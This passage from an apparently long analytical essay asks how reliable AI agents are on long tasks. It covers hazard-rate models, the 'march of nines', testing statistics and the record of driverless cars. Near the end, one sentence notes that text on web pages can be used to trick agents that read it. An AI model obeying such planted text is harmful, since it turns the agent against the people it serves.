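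It is also doubtful that the hazard rate really falls within a task. Ord had warned in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, with a constant hazard rate on each. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If all its tasks had the same half-life, that rate would imply 7% for eight-hour tasks, but the agent completes 29%, nearly all from the easy half.

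METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts would turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. So much of what looks like bad luck comes from tasks the agent consistently can't do, and it is more dependable on the others than its overall half-life suggests.

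Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that Hamilton's curves can't distinguish a falling hazard rate from a mixture of tasks of varying difficulty. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, the chance that two attempts at a task both succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long, however much tasks vary in difficulty. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found that the hazard rate appeared to rise during a task for nine of ten leading models. When Zhao used only tasks that humans had actually been timed on, the result was unclear for all ten.

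The test also assumes that the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task. Zhao checked this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work through chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains but in 573 of 800 at the long ones. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the last 24 steps as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the short-task level.

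These were small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents. But the experiment shows a weakness in $p^n$, which treats $p$ as fixed. If steps get harder in longer jobs, success rates from short tasks will overstate what an agent can do on long ones. Splitting up the work can restore accuracy, but only if someone or something checks each intermediate result.

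### Repairs and small gains

The simple model also leaves out repairs. Agents run tests, notice error messages and try again. Kwa and colleagues compared failed attempts by an early GPT-4 model and a later model, and found the later one much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. Repairs lower the hazard rate, which includes only mistakes that make the task fail. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine errors out of ten. Its failure rate is then 0.1% per step, so it can do 693 steps at 50% success instead of 69. But an agent has to notice an error to repair it, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled without clear feedback.

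The same arithmetic can work strongly in the agent's favor. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in the length of task that a model can complete. When $p$ is close to 1, the number of steps at 50% success is approximately

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.5% halves its failure rate and doubles the length of task it can finish with a 50% chance of success, from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Raising accuracy to 99.75% doubles the length again. A forecaster who watches only single-step scores would see progress flattening out and could badly overestimate the work that remains.

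High reliability on long tasks is still some way off, however. On the half-life model, completing 27-hour tasks 99% of the time would require a hazard rate 69 times lower than today's, or about six more doublings of the horizon. That is a large reduction, but not out of proportion to recent progress. In less than two years, the horizon rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes to 27 hours, which implies that the hazard rate fell about 27-fold, though METR measured the two horizons on different sets of tasks. Whether each further doubling takes about as much work as the earlier ones depends on whether the remaining causes of failure are as easy to find and fix.

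## Why do rare failures take so long to find, fix and rule out?

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress toward reliability as a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and reaching 99% adds the second. He roughly estimates that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. He thinks software agents face a similar problem wherever mistakes have serious consequences, as in production code that protects personal data.

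If Karpathy is right that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, equal amounts of work bring smaller and smaller visible gains. Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 90 failures per thousand tasks, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only nine. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first gain would expect the remaining ten failures to take about a ninth as much work to prevent as the first 90. But Karpathy offered the rule as a lesson from experience and didn't explain why it would be true.

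### When would every nine take the same work?

Suppose that an agent's failures come in many kinds, such as misreading one date format or deleting a file that another program needs. Kind $i$ ruins a fraction $r_i$ of tasks, and developers fix it for good the first time they see it. The chance that a kind stays hidden for $N$ tasks is $(1-r_i)^N$, or roughly $e^{-r_i N}$, so the expected failure rate after $N$ tasks is

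$$R(N) \approx \sum_i r_i\, e^{-r_i N}$$

Kinds of failure much more common than one in $N$ have almost certainly turned up by then, and developers have fixed them. Most of the much rarer kinds are still there. The damage they do depends on how many there are.

The simplest assumption is that kinds of failure are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of rarity. There are then as many kinds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on down. The number of kinds with rates between $r$ and $r+dr$ is $c\,dr/r$ for some constant $c$, and for large $N$ the sum becomes

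$$R(N) \approx \int_0^\infty r\,e^{-rN}\,\frac{c\,dr}{r} = \frac{c}{N}$$

If there are 23 kinds of failure in each tenfold band of frequency, starting at 1 in 100 tasks and getting rarer, $c$ is about 10 and the agent initially fails 10% of its tasks. Its failure rate falls to 1% after 1,000 tasks, 0.1% after 10,000 and 0.01% after 100,000. Each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many tasks in total, but only another 23 fixes.

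Karpathy's rule therefore holds for this agent if most of the work is fixing failures and rare failures are no harder to fix than common ones. If most of the work is finding failures, each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before, unless developers can cut the work per test to a tenth.

Rarer kinds of failure may also be more numerous. If the number of kinds between $r$ and $r+dr$ is $c\,r^{-a}\,dr/r$, with $a$ below 1, the same integral gives

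$$R(N) \propto N^{-(1-a)}$$

| Kinds of failure in each tenfold rarer band | $a$ | Failure rate after $N$ tasks falls as | Total tasks, for one more nine | Fixes, compared with the previous nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | −1 | $1/N^2$ | 3.2 times as many | A third as many |
| The same number | 0 | $1/N$ | 10 times | The same number |
| 3.2 times as many | 0.5 | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 100 times | 10 times |
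| 5.6 times as many | 0.75 | $1/\sqrt[4]{N}$ | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |

Karpathy's rule that each nine of reliability takes a constant amount of work therefore describes an intermediate case. If there are few rare kinds of failure, each nine takes less work than the last, and a forecaster who applied the rule would overestimate the remaining work. The same forecaster would greatly underestimate it if there were many.

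A system's current failure rate doesn't show whether its failures come from a few kinds of event or from many rarer ones. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Philip Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary self-driving systems that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, the surprises come from 100 kinds of event, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing exposes every kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. In the second, the surprises come from 100,000 kinds of event, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing exposes 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

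Engineers can tell the two systems apart by continuing to count new kinds of failure. In the model, these appear at a rate equal to the remaining failure rate, so they should become rarer in the first system and keep appearing at the same pace in the second. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends this count to estimate how many unknown problems are left, provided that the testers are really looking for them.

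### Rare faults in real systems

Some of the best evidence that real software has a long tail of rare faults comes from data E. N. Adams published in 1984 on IBM's large systems. About a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Adams could measure such low rates because many customers were running the same software at once. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that few other studies of software faults record how much people used the software. IBM had those figures because it charged customers by machine use.

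A fault that causes a failure on average once every 5,000 years of operation is harmless for most purposes. But a machine that runs continuously with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year, and fixing any one of them would lengthen the average time between failures by less than two hours.

Littlewood and Strigini also followed the testing of a command-and-control system, in which programmers tried to fix the cause of each failure. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the average time to the next failure, as estimated by a statistical model, was 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units and the average had risen to 1,054. So 11.7 times as much testing made the program 3.65 times as reliable. That is close to the square-root row of the table. At the same rate, making the program ten times as reliable, which adds one nine, would take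 about 80 times as much testing. This is only one program, but Littlewood and Strigini say they consistently saw diminishing returns in their work.

Engineers had noticed a similar pattern decades earlier. ReliaSoft's *Duane Model* describes a 1962 report in which J. T. Duane plotted failures of several systems during their development. On logarithmic scales, the average time between failures rose in a straight line with total operating time, as it would if the failure rate followed a power law like the ones above. The NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* argues instead that most data show a brief period of frequent failures and then a long period at a constant low rate. That would be worse than any row of the table, because further testing after the early fixes would hardly improve reliability. In a short test, a very shallow power law is also hard to distinguish from a constant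 failure rate.

Driving probably has an even longer tail than office software, since ordinary things can combine in so many ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the sign is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car could be trained on thousands of examples of pedestrians, poles and stop signs and still get this wrong.

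Koopman also doubts the model's assumption that developers fix a failure for good once they have seen it. In 2026, Wired reported that a school district had tried to help train Waymo's driverless taxis to stop for school buses, and that it hadn't worked. In conventional software, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and change it. A system that learned from examples has no such line, and Koopman suspects that it can take a lot of work to find which new examples would correct its behavior. If each fix works only half the time, developers have to see each kind of failure twice on average. That doubles the number of fixes they have to attempt but doesn't change the slope. It would be much worse if the rare kinds were also the hardest to fix, which is possible because a few examples may not be enough to teach the right behavior.

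Developers may not have to fix every kind of failure if the system can recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may not be enough if surprises have a heavy tail, so a vehicle also needs a way to detect novelty and stay safe. An agent that stopped and asked for help on every unfamiliar task would do little damage, but it would still need a person to ask. Koopman describes detection as far from solved, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations that their training didn't cover.

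### How many clean runs does it take to show a nine?

Even a system that has already reached the necessary reliability may need a great deal of testing before anyone can know it. If an agent fails at a fraction $p$ of tasks, it gets through $N$ tasks in a row without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. So after $N$ clean tasks, a tester can say with 95% confidence that

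$$p < \frac{3}{N}$$

By the statistical rule of three, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300 tasks without a failure, 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.99% takes about 30,000. If one task fails, the 3,000 rises to about 4,700. Someone also has to check whether each result is right. At an hour per task, checking 3,000 tasks takes about a year and a half of full-time work. The tasks also have to resemble the real work, because success on easy tasks wouldn't show that an agent is reliable on hard ones.

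Showing that serious failures are rare takes an enormous amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. By the time of the report, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven far more.

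Testers need the fewest miles when the cars have a perfect record. If the cars killed people at about the human rate, testers would have to see about 96 deaths to measure that rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries take less driving to test because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone, and that the better the cars became, the harder it would be to measure their safety.

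Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993. They calculated that if an observer with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the observer should put the chance of it running for a further time $t$ without failing at $t_0/(t_0+t)$. The program therefore has only an even chance of running as long again. Critical systems on airliners are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would have to watch such a system run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it even odds of lasting another billion. To be confident after a much shorter test, an observer has to be nearly convinced before the test begins, on grounds such as a simple design or a long record with similar products.

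The required reliability may still be achievable. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) cites an estimate, based on years of flying, that software causes about one accident per ten million hours for each aircraft system. Engineers had built software that was more reliable than they could have shown by testing it beforehand. An AI agent could likewise be good enough to work alone well before its developers have the evidence to show it. For the most demanding uses, gathering that evidence may be most of the work that a ladder of autonomy levels leaves out.

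### Can developers get around the arithmetic?

The essay *What's hard about long tails* argues that when most of the value lies in the tail, fixing problems as they arise can't capture it. In its example, an insurer prevents every kind of fire it has seen, which eliminates 95% of fires, but still goes broke from the few enormous ones. A commenter replied that large technology companies build complex software by fixing bugs as they come up, and that a product only has to fail rarely enough for people to buy it, a threshold that varies by field. The essay's author agreed that such software can be very valuable despite having many bugs. This seems right, and it means that agents whose mistakes do little harm need few nines of reliability. But the commenter also thought that reaching the threshold usually takes more effort than people expect.

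Another reply in the same discussion was that a system that generalizes well would handle rare cases it had never seen. In the model, a new AI system that avoids nine in ten kinds of failure at every level of rarity gains a nine of reliability before any testing. A system that avoids only the common kinds gains much less, because developers would soon have found those anyway.

Patel put a version of this argument to Karpathy, suggesting that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and that language models already have a good deal of both. Putting an agent to work in a new field might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this groundwork the models really provide, and said they were still fallible and had many gaps.

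The evidence since then favors Patel somewhat. The half-life model implies that agents' hazard rate fell 27-fold in less than two years, a gain of 1.4 nines, while Tesla took about five years to gain two or three. The comparison is loose, since the agents' gains were on tests with checkable answers and started from a much lower level of reliability. Faster gains also don't show that each nine took less work, because AI developers kept increasing their spending. Conventional software is a milder precedent. According to Littlewood, the time between Windows failures rose from about 300 hours in the 1995 and 1998 versions to about 3,000 hours later, even though Windows had grown larger and probably contained more faults.

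Agents can also practice in parallel. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* explains that driverless cars improve as they travel more miles, and that developers' small test fleets were collecting those miles slowly. Patel pointed out that another copy of an agent costs far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed that working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything physical.

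Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each does 100 short tasks a day, for a total of a million tasks a day. The agent in the earlier example, with its kinds of failure spread evenly, would go from a 10% failure rate to 0.001% in a day, if engineers could keep up with the fixes. If the failure rate instead fell with the square root of the number of tasks, from 1% after the first thousand, it would be 0.03% by the end of the day, which is still a gain of one and a half nines. If the developer can also increase the number of practice tasks tenfold every year, an agent with evenly spread kinds of failure would gain a steady one nine a year, much as in Karpathy's march of nines.

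Parallel practice helps with rare failures, however, only if they occur during the practice and are detected. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn about the "pesticide paradox" in simulated driving. When engineers fix bugs until a system passes its tests, it is free only of the bugs that those tests can find. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible since their first paper. Their main doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and the scoring program could be trusted. Even a billion practice runs can't reveal a kind of mistake that the scoring program counts as a success. So parallel practice helps most with tasks such as writing code against a thorough set of tests, and least with tasks where people disagree about what a good result is or learn of a mistake months later.

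A new version of a system can remove old faults but add new ones. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable. One bad release can outweigh years of good service. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent unintended orders to the stock market. A participant in the long-tails discussion who worked at a rival firm at the time recalled that Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and that the incident ended the company.

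A new version also restarts the count of clean runs. Strictly, 3,000 tasks without a failure are evidence only about the version that did them, so a developer who replaces the model every few months has to repeat the test each time. Testers can carry over some confidence from earlier versions, but not much. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a development method has produced an acceptable system in all $n$ of its previous uses, and an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next system is acceptable at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five acceptable versions in a row, that is about 86% for the sixth, which is less than one nine (90%).

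## What happened when cars moved up the driving levels?

Driverless cars offer the longest record of what happens between a supervised demonstration and a service with nobody at the wheel. In 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. In 1995, a later vehicle from the university steered itself for 98% of a trip of about 2,850 miles across the United States, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brake. That share of the steering was close to 99%, or two nines, 25 years before the public could hail a car with no driver.

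Progress then looked fast for a while. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google hired several of the engineers and started its own project in 2009. By October 2010, its cars had driven 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 miles with only occasional help.

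Many people in the industry concluded that driverless cars were a few years away.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Public driverless rides began in October 2020 |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's first passenger rides without a supervisor in the car came in January 2026 |
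| August 2016 | Ford: level 4 cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford and its partner closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft: most of its rides in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none by 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis at large scale in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
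| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None that year |

All six promises were too early, but companies made them while trying to attract customers and investors, so the promised dates were probably earlier than those forecast by people with nothing to sell.

Google's project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, went more slowly than Brin expected. In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. In 2017, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told conference audiences that fully self-driving cars "are here". But the taxi service that Waymo launched in December 2018 still had staff behind the wheel. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, ten years after the project's 1,000 miles without an intervention.

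By January 2020, Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads, more than 99% of them after the successes of 2010. Miles are an imperfect measure of effort because each one takes less effort as a fleet grows. Still, a forecaster who thought the 2010 cars were most of the way to full autonomy would have overlooked nearly all of the road testing.

Expanding the service has gone faster than starting it. Waymo took eleven years to open its first city to the public and almost four more to open San Francisco to everyone, in June 2024. It now serves 14 US cities, and in October it let anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa use the service. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and three months later the total was 271.3 million. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, more than twice what it drove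 in its first eleven years. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, up 50% on a year earlier.

Throughout this growth, Waymo has stayed at level 4.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, which now covers its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its own crash data comes from reports it must file with the regulator, NHTSA. For human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

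The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they account only for chance variation in the number of crashes Waymo's cars had.

| Type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
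| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The result in the last row depends more on the choice of human benchmark than on chance. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the human crash count accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The serious-injury comparison has no such adjustment, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly better than they are. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get almost no snow.

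The reductions also differ by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types and needs no mileage data, supports the intersection result.

Independent figures are less positive but still favor Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered four cities from 2021 to 2024, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than humans in one of them,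 Austin, where it hadn't yet opened to the public. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more skeptical because crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles. In that comparison, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety aids. So newer cars' better brakes and sensors explain little of the difference.

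Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths. Crash data also omit some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and NHTSA's crash reports rarely include incidents like that.

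Still, Waymo's system is very likely much safer than the average human driver within its operating domain. Anyone who said in 2020 that rare events would keep driverless cars from matching people on ordinary city streets was wrong.

### Two routes to an empty driver's seat

In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, rejected the idea that driver assistance would gradually improve until cars could drive themselves. He compared it to expecting to fly one day by working hard at jumping. An assistance system can leave uncertain situations to the driver, but a driverless car has to handle every situation itself.

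Urmson's other concern was that drivers pay less attention as the assistance gets better. Google had seen this around 2012, when it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, on condition that they kept watching the road. One employee turned around at 65 miles per hour to look for a laptop in the back seat. Google dropped the product and aimed directly at a car that needed no driver.

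Tesla started by selling customers a level 2 driver-assistance system and used data from their driving to improve it, expecting that it would eventually need no supervision. In June 2025, it launched a taxi service in Austin with an employee in the front seat of each car. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that the first passenger rides without an employee in front began seven months later, in "a few" cars. In May 2026, Carscoops counted 20 unsupervised Teslas: 14 in Austin, three in Dallas and three in Houston.

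The service has grown since then. By September, Tesla had driven a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 a short time before, according to Electrek. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) listed seven cities where Tesla ran cars with no monitor inside in early November: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. By December, the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Some of the cars there are Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel. However, EVwire noted that Tesla's second-quarter report still listed a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area.

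Tesla says its robotaxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised miles. Tesla's safety report lists no injuries between January 22 and October 18, which is encouraging but weak evidence. By the rule of three, a million miles without an injury crash would show only that the cars have fewer than about three such crashes per million miles, close to the human rate of 3.25 in Waymo's Austin comparison.

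Tesla customers' cars are still at level 2. In January 2026, Musk said safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Customers passed that mark by May, but Hawkins reported that their cars still needed a fully attentive driver.

Urmson's comparison with jumping now looks too strong, since Tesla did get from driver assistance to cars with nobody at the wheel. But it got there more than five years after Waymo, and Waymo drives about 50 times as far in one quarter as Tesla's unsupervised cars had driven in total by September. Starting with driver assistance may not be the main reason Tesla is behind. Waymo started earlier and uses laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Aiming directly at driverless service also didn't guarantee success, since Cruise and Argo AI tried it and their owners gave up.

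The industry as a whole didn't reach the levels in order. Honda leased the first approved level 3 cars to customers in March 2021, five months after Waymo opened its level 4 service to the public. A forecaster waiting for level 3 as a sign that level 4 was near would have seen that sign only after level 4 had arrived.

### What level 4 leaves out

Waymo's taxis run with nobody behind the wheel, but remote workers still help them. When a car can't interpret something, it can contact a worker, who might tell it which lane to take or suggest a path. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four for every hundred rides, or one every 49 seconds on average.

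The rate was 4.9 stops per thousand miles, the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo's cars therefore request help about 7,000 times as often as they have a crash that injures someone. The gap is this large because the car usually detects that it is stuck and stops safely. This achievement is probably much of the reason Waymo could remove the driver before its software could handle every situation. But if the rate stays flat, requests for help will grow as fast as mileage.

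Waymo says outside auditors have confirmed that its cars are autonomous by the industry's standards. But they aren't fully autonomous in the strict sense, because staff are on call. Tesla's aren't either. Musk said Tesla's staff move stuck vehicles remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

The operating domain also has limits that the level number doesn't show. Analysts point out that Waymo's crash record comes only from urban roads it had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Snow remains difficult. The domain can also shrink. In 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and began gradually restoring access at the end of July. Its average weekly rides in California were about 9% lower in July and August than in June.

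No company has reached level 5, where the operating domain has no limits. In 2018, a year after announcing that self-driving cars had arrived, Krafcik said he wasn't sure the industry would ever get there. In 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, declined to give a date and said the real challenge was building confidence that the technology could manage any situation in any condition.

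Companies also have little financial incentive to build level 5 cars. A taxi company can reach most of its customers without serving remote mountain roads, so the hardest conditions bring in the least revenue. The absence of level 5 cars is therefore evidence of both the difficulty of the last step and the weak financial incentive to take it.

### What can disengagement reports show?

For years, the main public measure of progress toward driverless cars was California's count of disengagements. Companies testing autonomous cars there must report each time the system fails and hands over control, or the test driver has to take over for safety. Google's first report, for the period up to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. In 2020, Waymo reported one every 30,000 miles or so, about 24 times as far between disengagements.

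In 2021 Waymo's figure fell back to one in about 8,000 miles. The software is unlikely to have become nearly four times worse. Waymo was moving much of its testing to San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive, so the figure depended on where the cars drove as well as how well they drove.

A disengagement also doesn't mean that the car would have crashed. Google's first report included 69 cases in which drivers had taken over for safety. Google replayed them in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13. The same software looks worse with a cautious driver who takes over early. Companies have also disagreed about what to count. In 2018, Apple reported a disengagement every 1.1 miles and Waymo reported one every 11,000 miles, but Apple had been logging even trivial ones.

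The reports can show whether a company's system is improving if the company keeps testing in the same places under the same rules. Their descriptions of causes can also show which problems persist. They can't be used to rank companies or to tell how close a car is to working without a driver. They also leave out the two largest bodies of experience, which are Waymo's paid driverless service and the supervised driving that Tesla's customers do.

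### Is driving solved?

In 2010 the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won when it came due in March 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By then, members of the public could hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix, but Americans could not buy a car that could drive itself everywhere, so the winner of any such bet depends heavily on its wording.

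The wider dispute has the same problem. Dolgov's test, which Waymo passes, is whether a car needs a human driver behind the wheel, and he calls everything else nuance. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said self-driving was "nowhere near done". He would call it done when it was so widespread that people no longer needed a driver's license. He also said companies hadn't removed the person but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

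Part of this is about definitions, but part is about cost, which Karpathy thought Waymo would struggle with for a long time. The evidence since then is mixed. Waymo has many more riders, yet 47.9% of its California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or been positioning them for new areas. Neither explanation would mean the cars drive badly. It is fairest to say that Waymo has solved taxi driving in much of several warm cities, with remote help, but nobody has solved driving in general.

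### How far does the comparison with AI agents go?

Several things that slowed driverless cars apply less to software agents. A car has a fraction of a second to avoid a collision, and a collision can't be undone. An agent can usually wait, and its mistakes are often reversible.

Regulation held cars back too. In California, companies need separate permits to test with a driver, test without one and offer a driverless service, and a second agency has to approve paid rides. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the accident, and Cruise's owner, GM, gave up on robotaxis the following year. No state requires a permit for each stage of a coding agent's release. Cars also differ in hardware, since a taxi company has to buy, charge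 and clean each one.

Other differences make autonomy easier for cars. Driving is one task with a few outputs, mainly steering and speed, on roads that governments have standardized. When Waymo enters a new city, most of what its system learned in the last one still applies. An agent doing a whole office's work has to handle contracts, budgets, complaints and any other work that comes in, and skill at one task may not help much with another.

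A car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over and call for help, which delays the trip by a few minutes, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. A car's worst mistakes are obvious at once, unlike many of an agent's. Agents also face more deliberate attacks. Anyone who can put text on a web page can try to trick an agent that reads it, while few people try to make driverless taxis crash.

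The differences between cars and agents mostly favor agents in narrow work with clear results and reversible mistakes, so the ten years Google's project took to go from early successes to public service are probably too pessimistic a guide for that work. Those ten years are a poor guide to full autonomy in the strict sense, because cars haven't reached it either. The closest equivalent to Waymo's service would be an agent that handles refund requests for one company and passes four in every hundred to a person. It could be very useful and spread quickly to other companies, but a forecaster couldn't use its level 4 label to predict when an agent could take over everyone else's job at a company.

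## Have earlier forecasts been too early or too late?

The companies that promised driverless cars too early had products and shares to sell, but people underestimate how long their projects will take even when they have nothing to gain. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this the planning fallacy. It affects even people who have missed many deadlines before. They noted it in scientists, writers, and engineers estimating repair times at power stations. It often persisted even when there was a penalty for underestimating.

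Kahneman and Tversky argue that plans are too optimistic because planners think about the steps of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. A building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong with deliveries, labor or the weather. If twenty independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying it, the chance of avoiding all of them is 36%. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because people don't move far from their first estimate.

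Kahneman had seen this himself, in an episode that *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a high-school course on judgment and decision-making. After about a year, each member wrote down how long the team needed to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

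### Forecasting from similar projects

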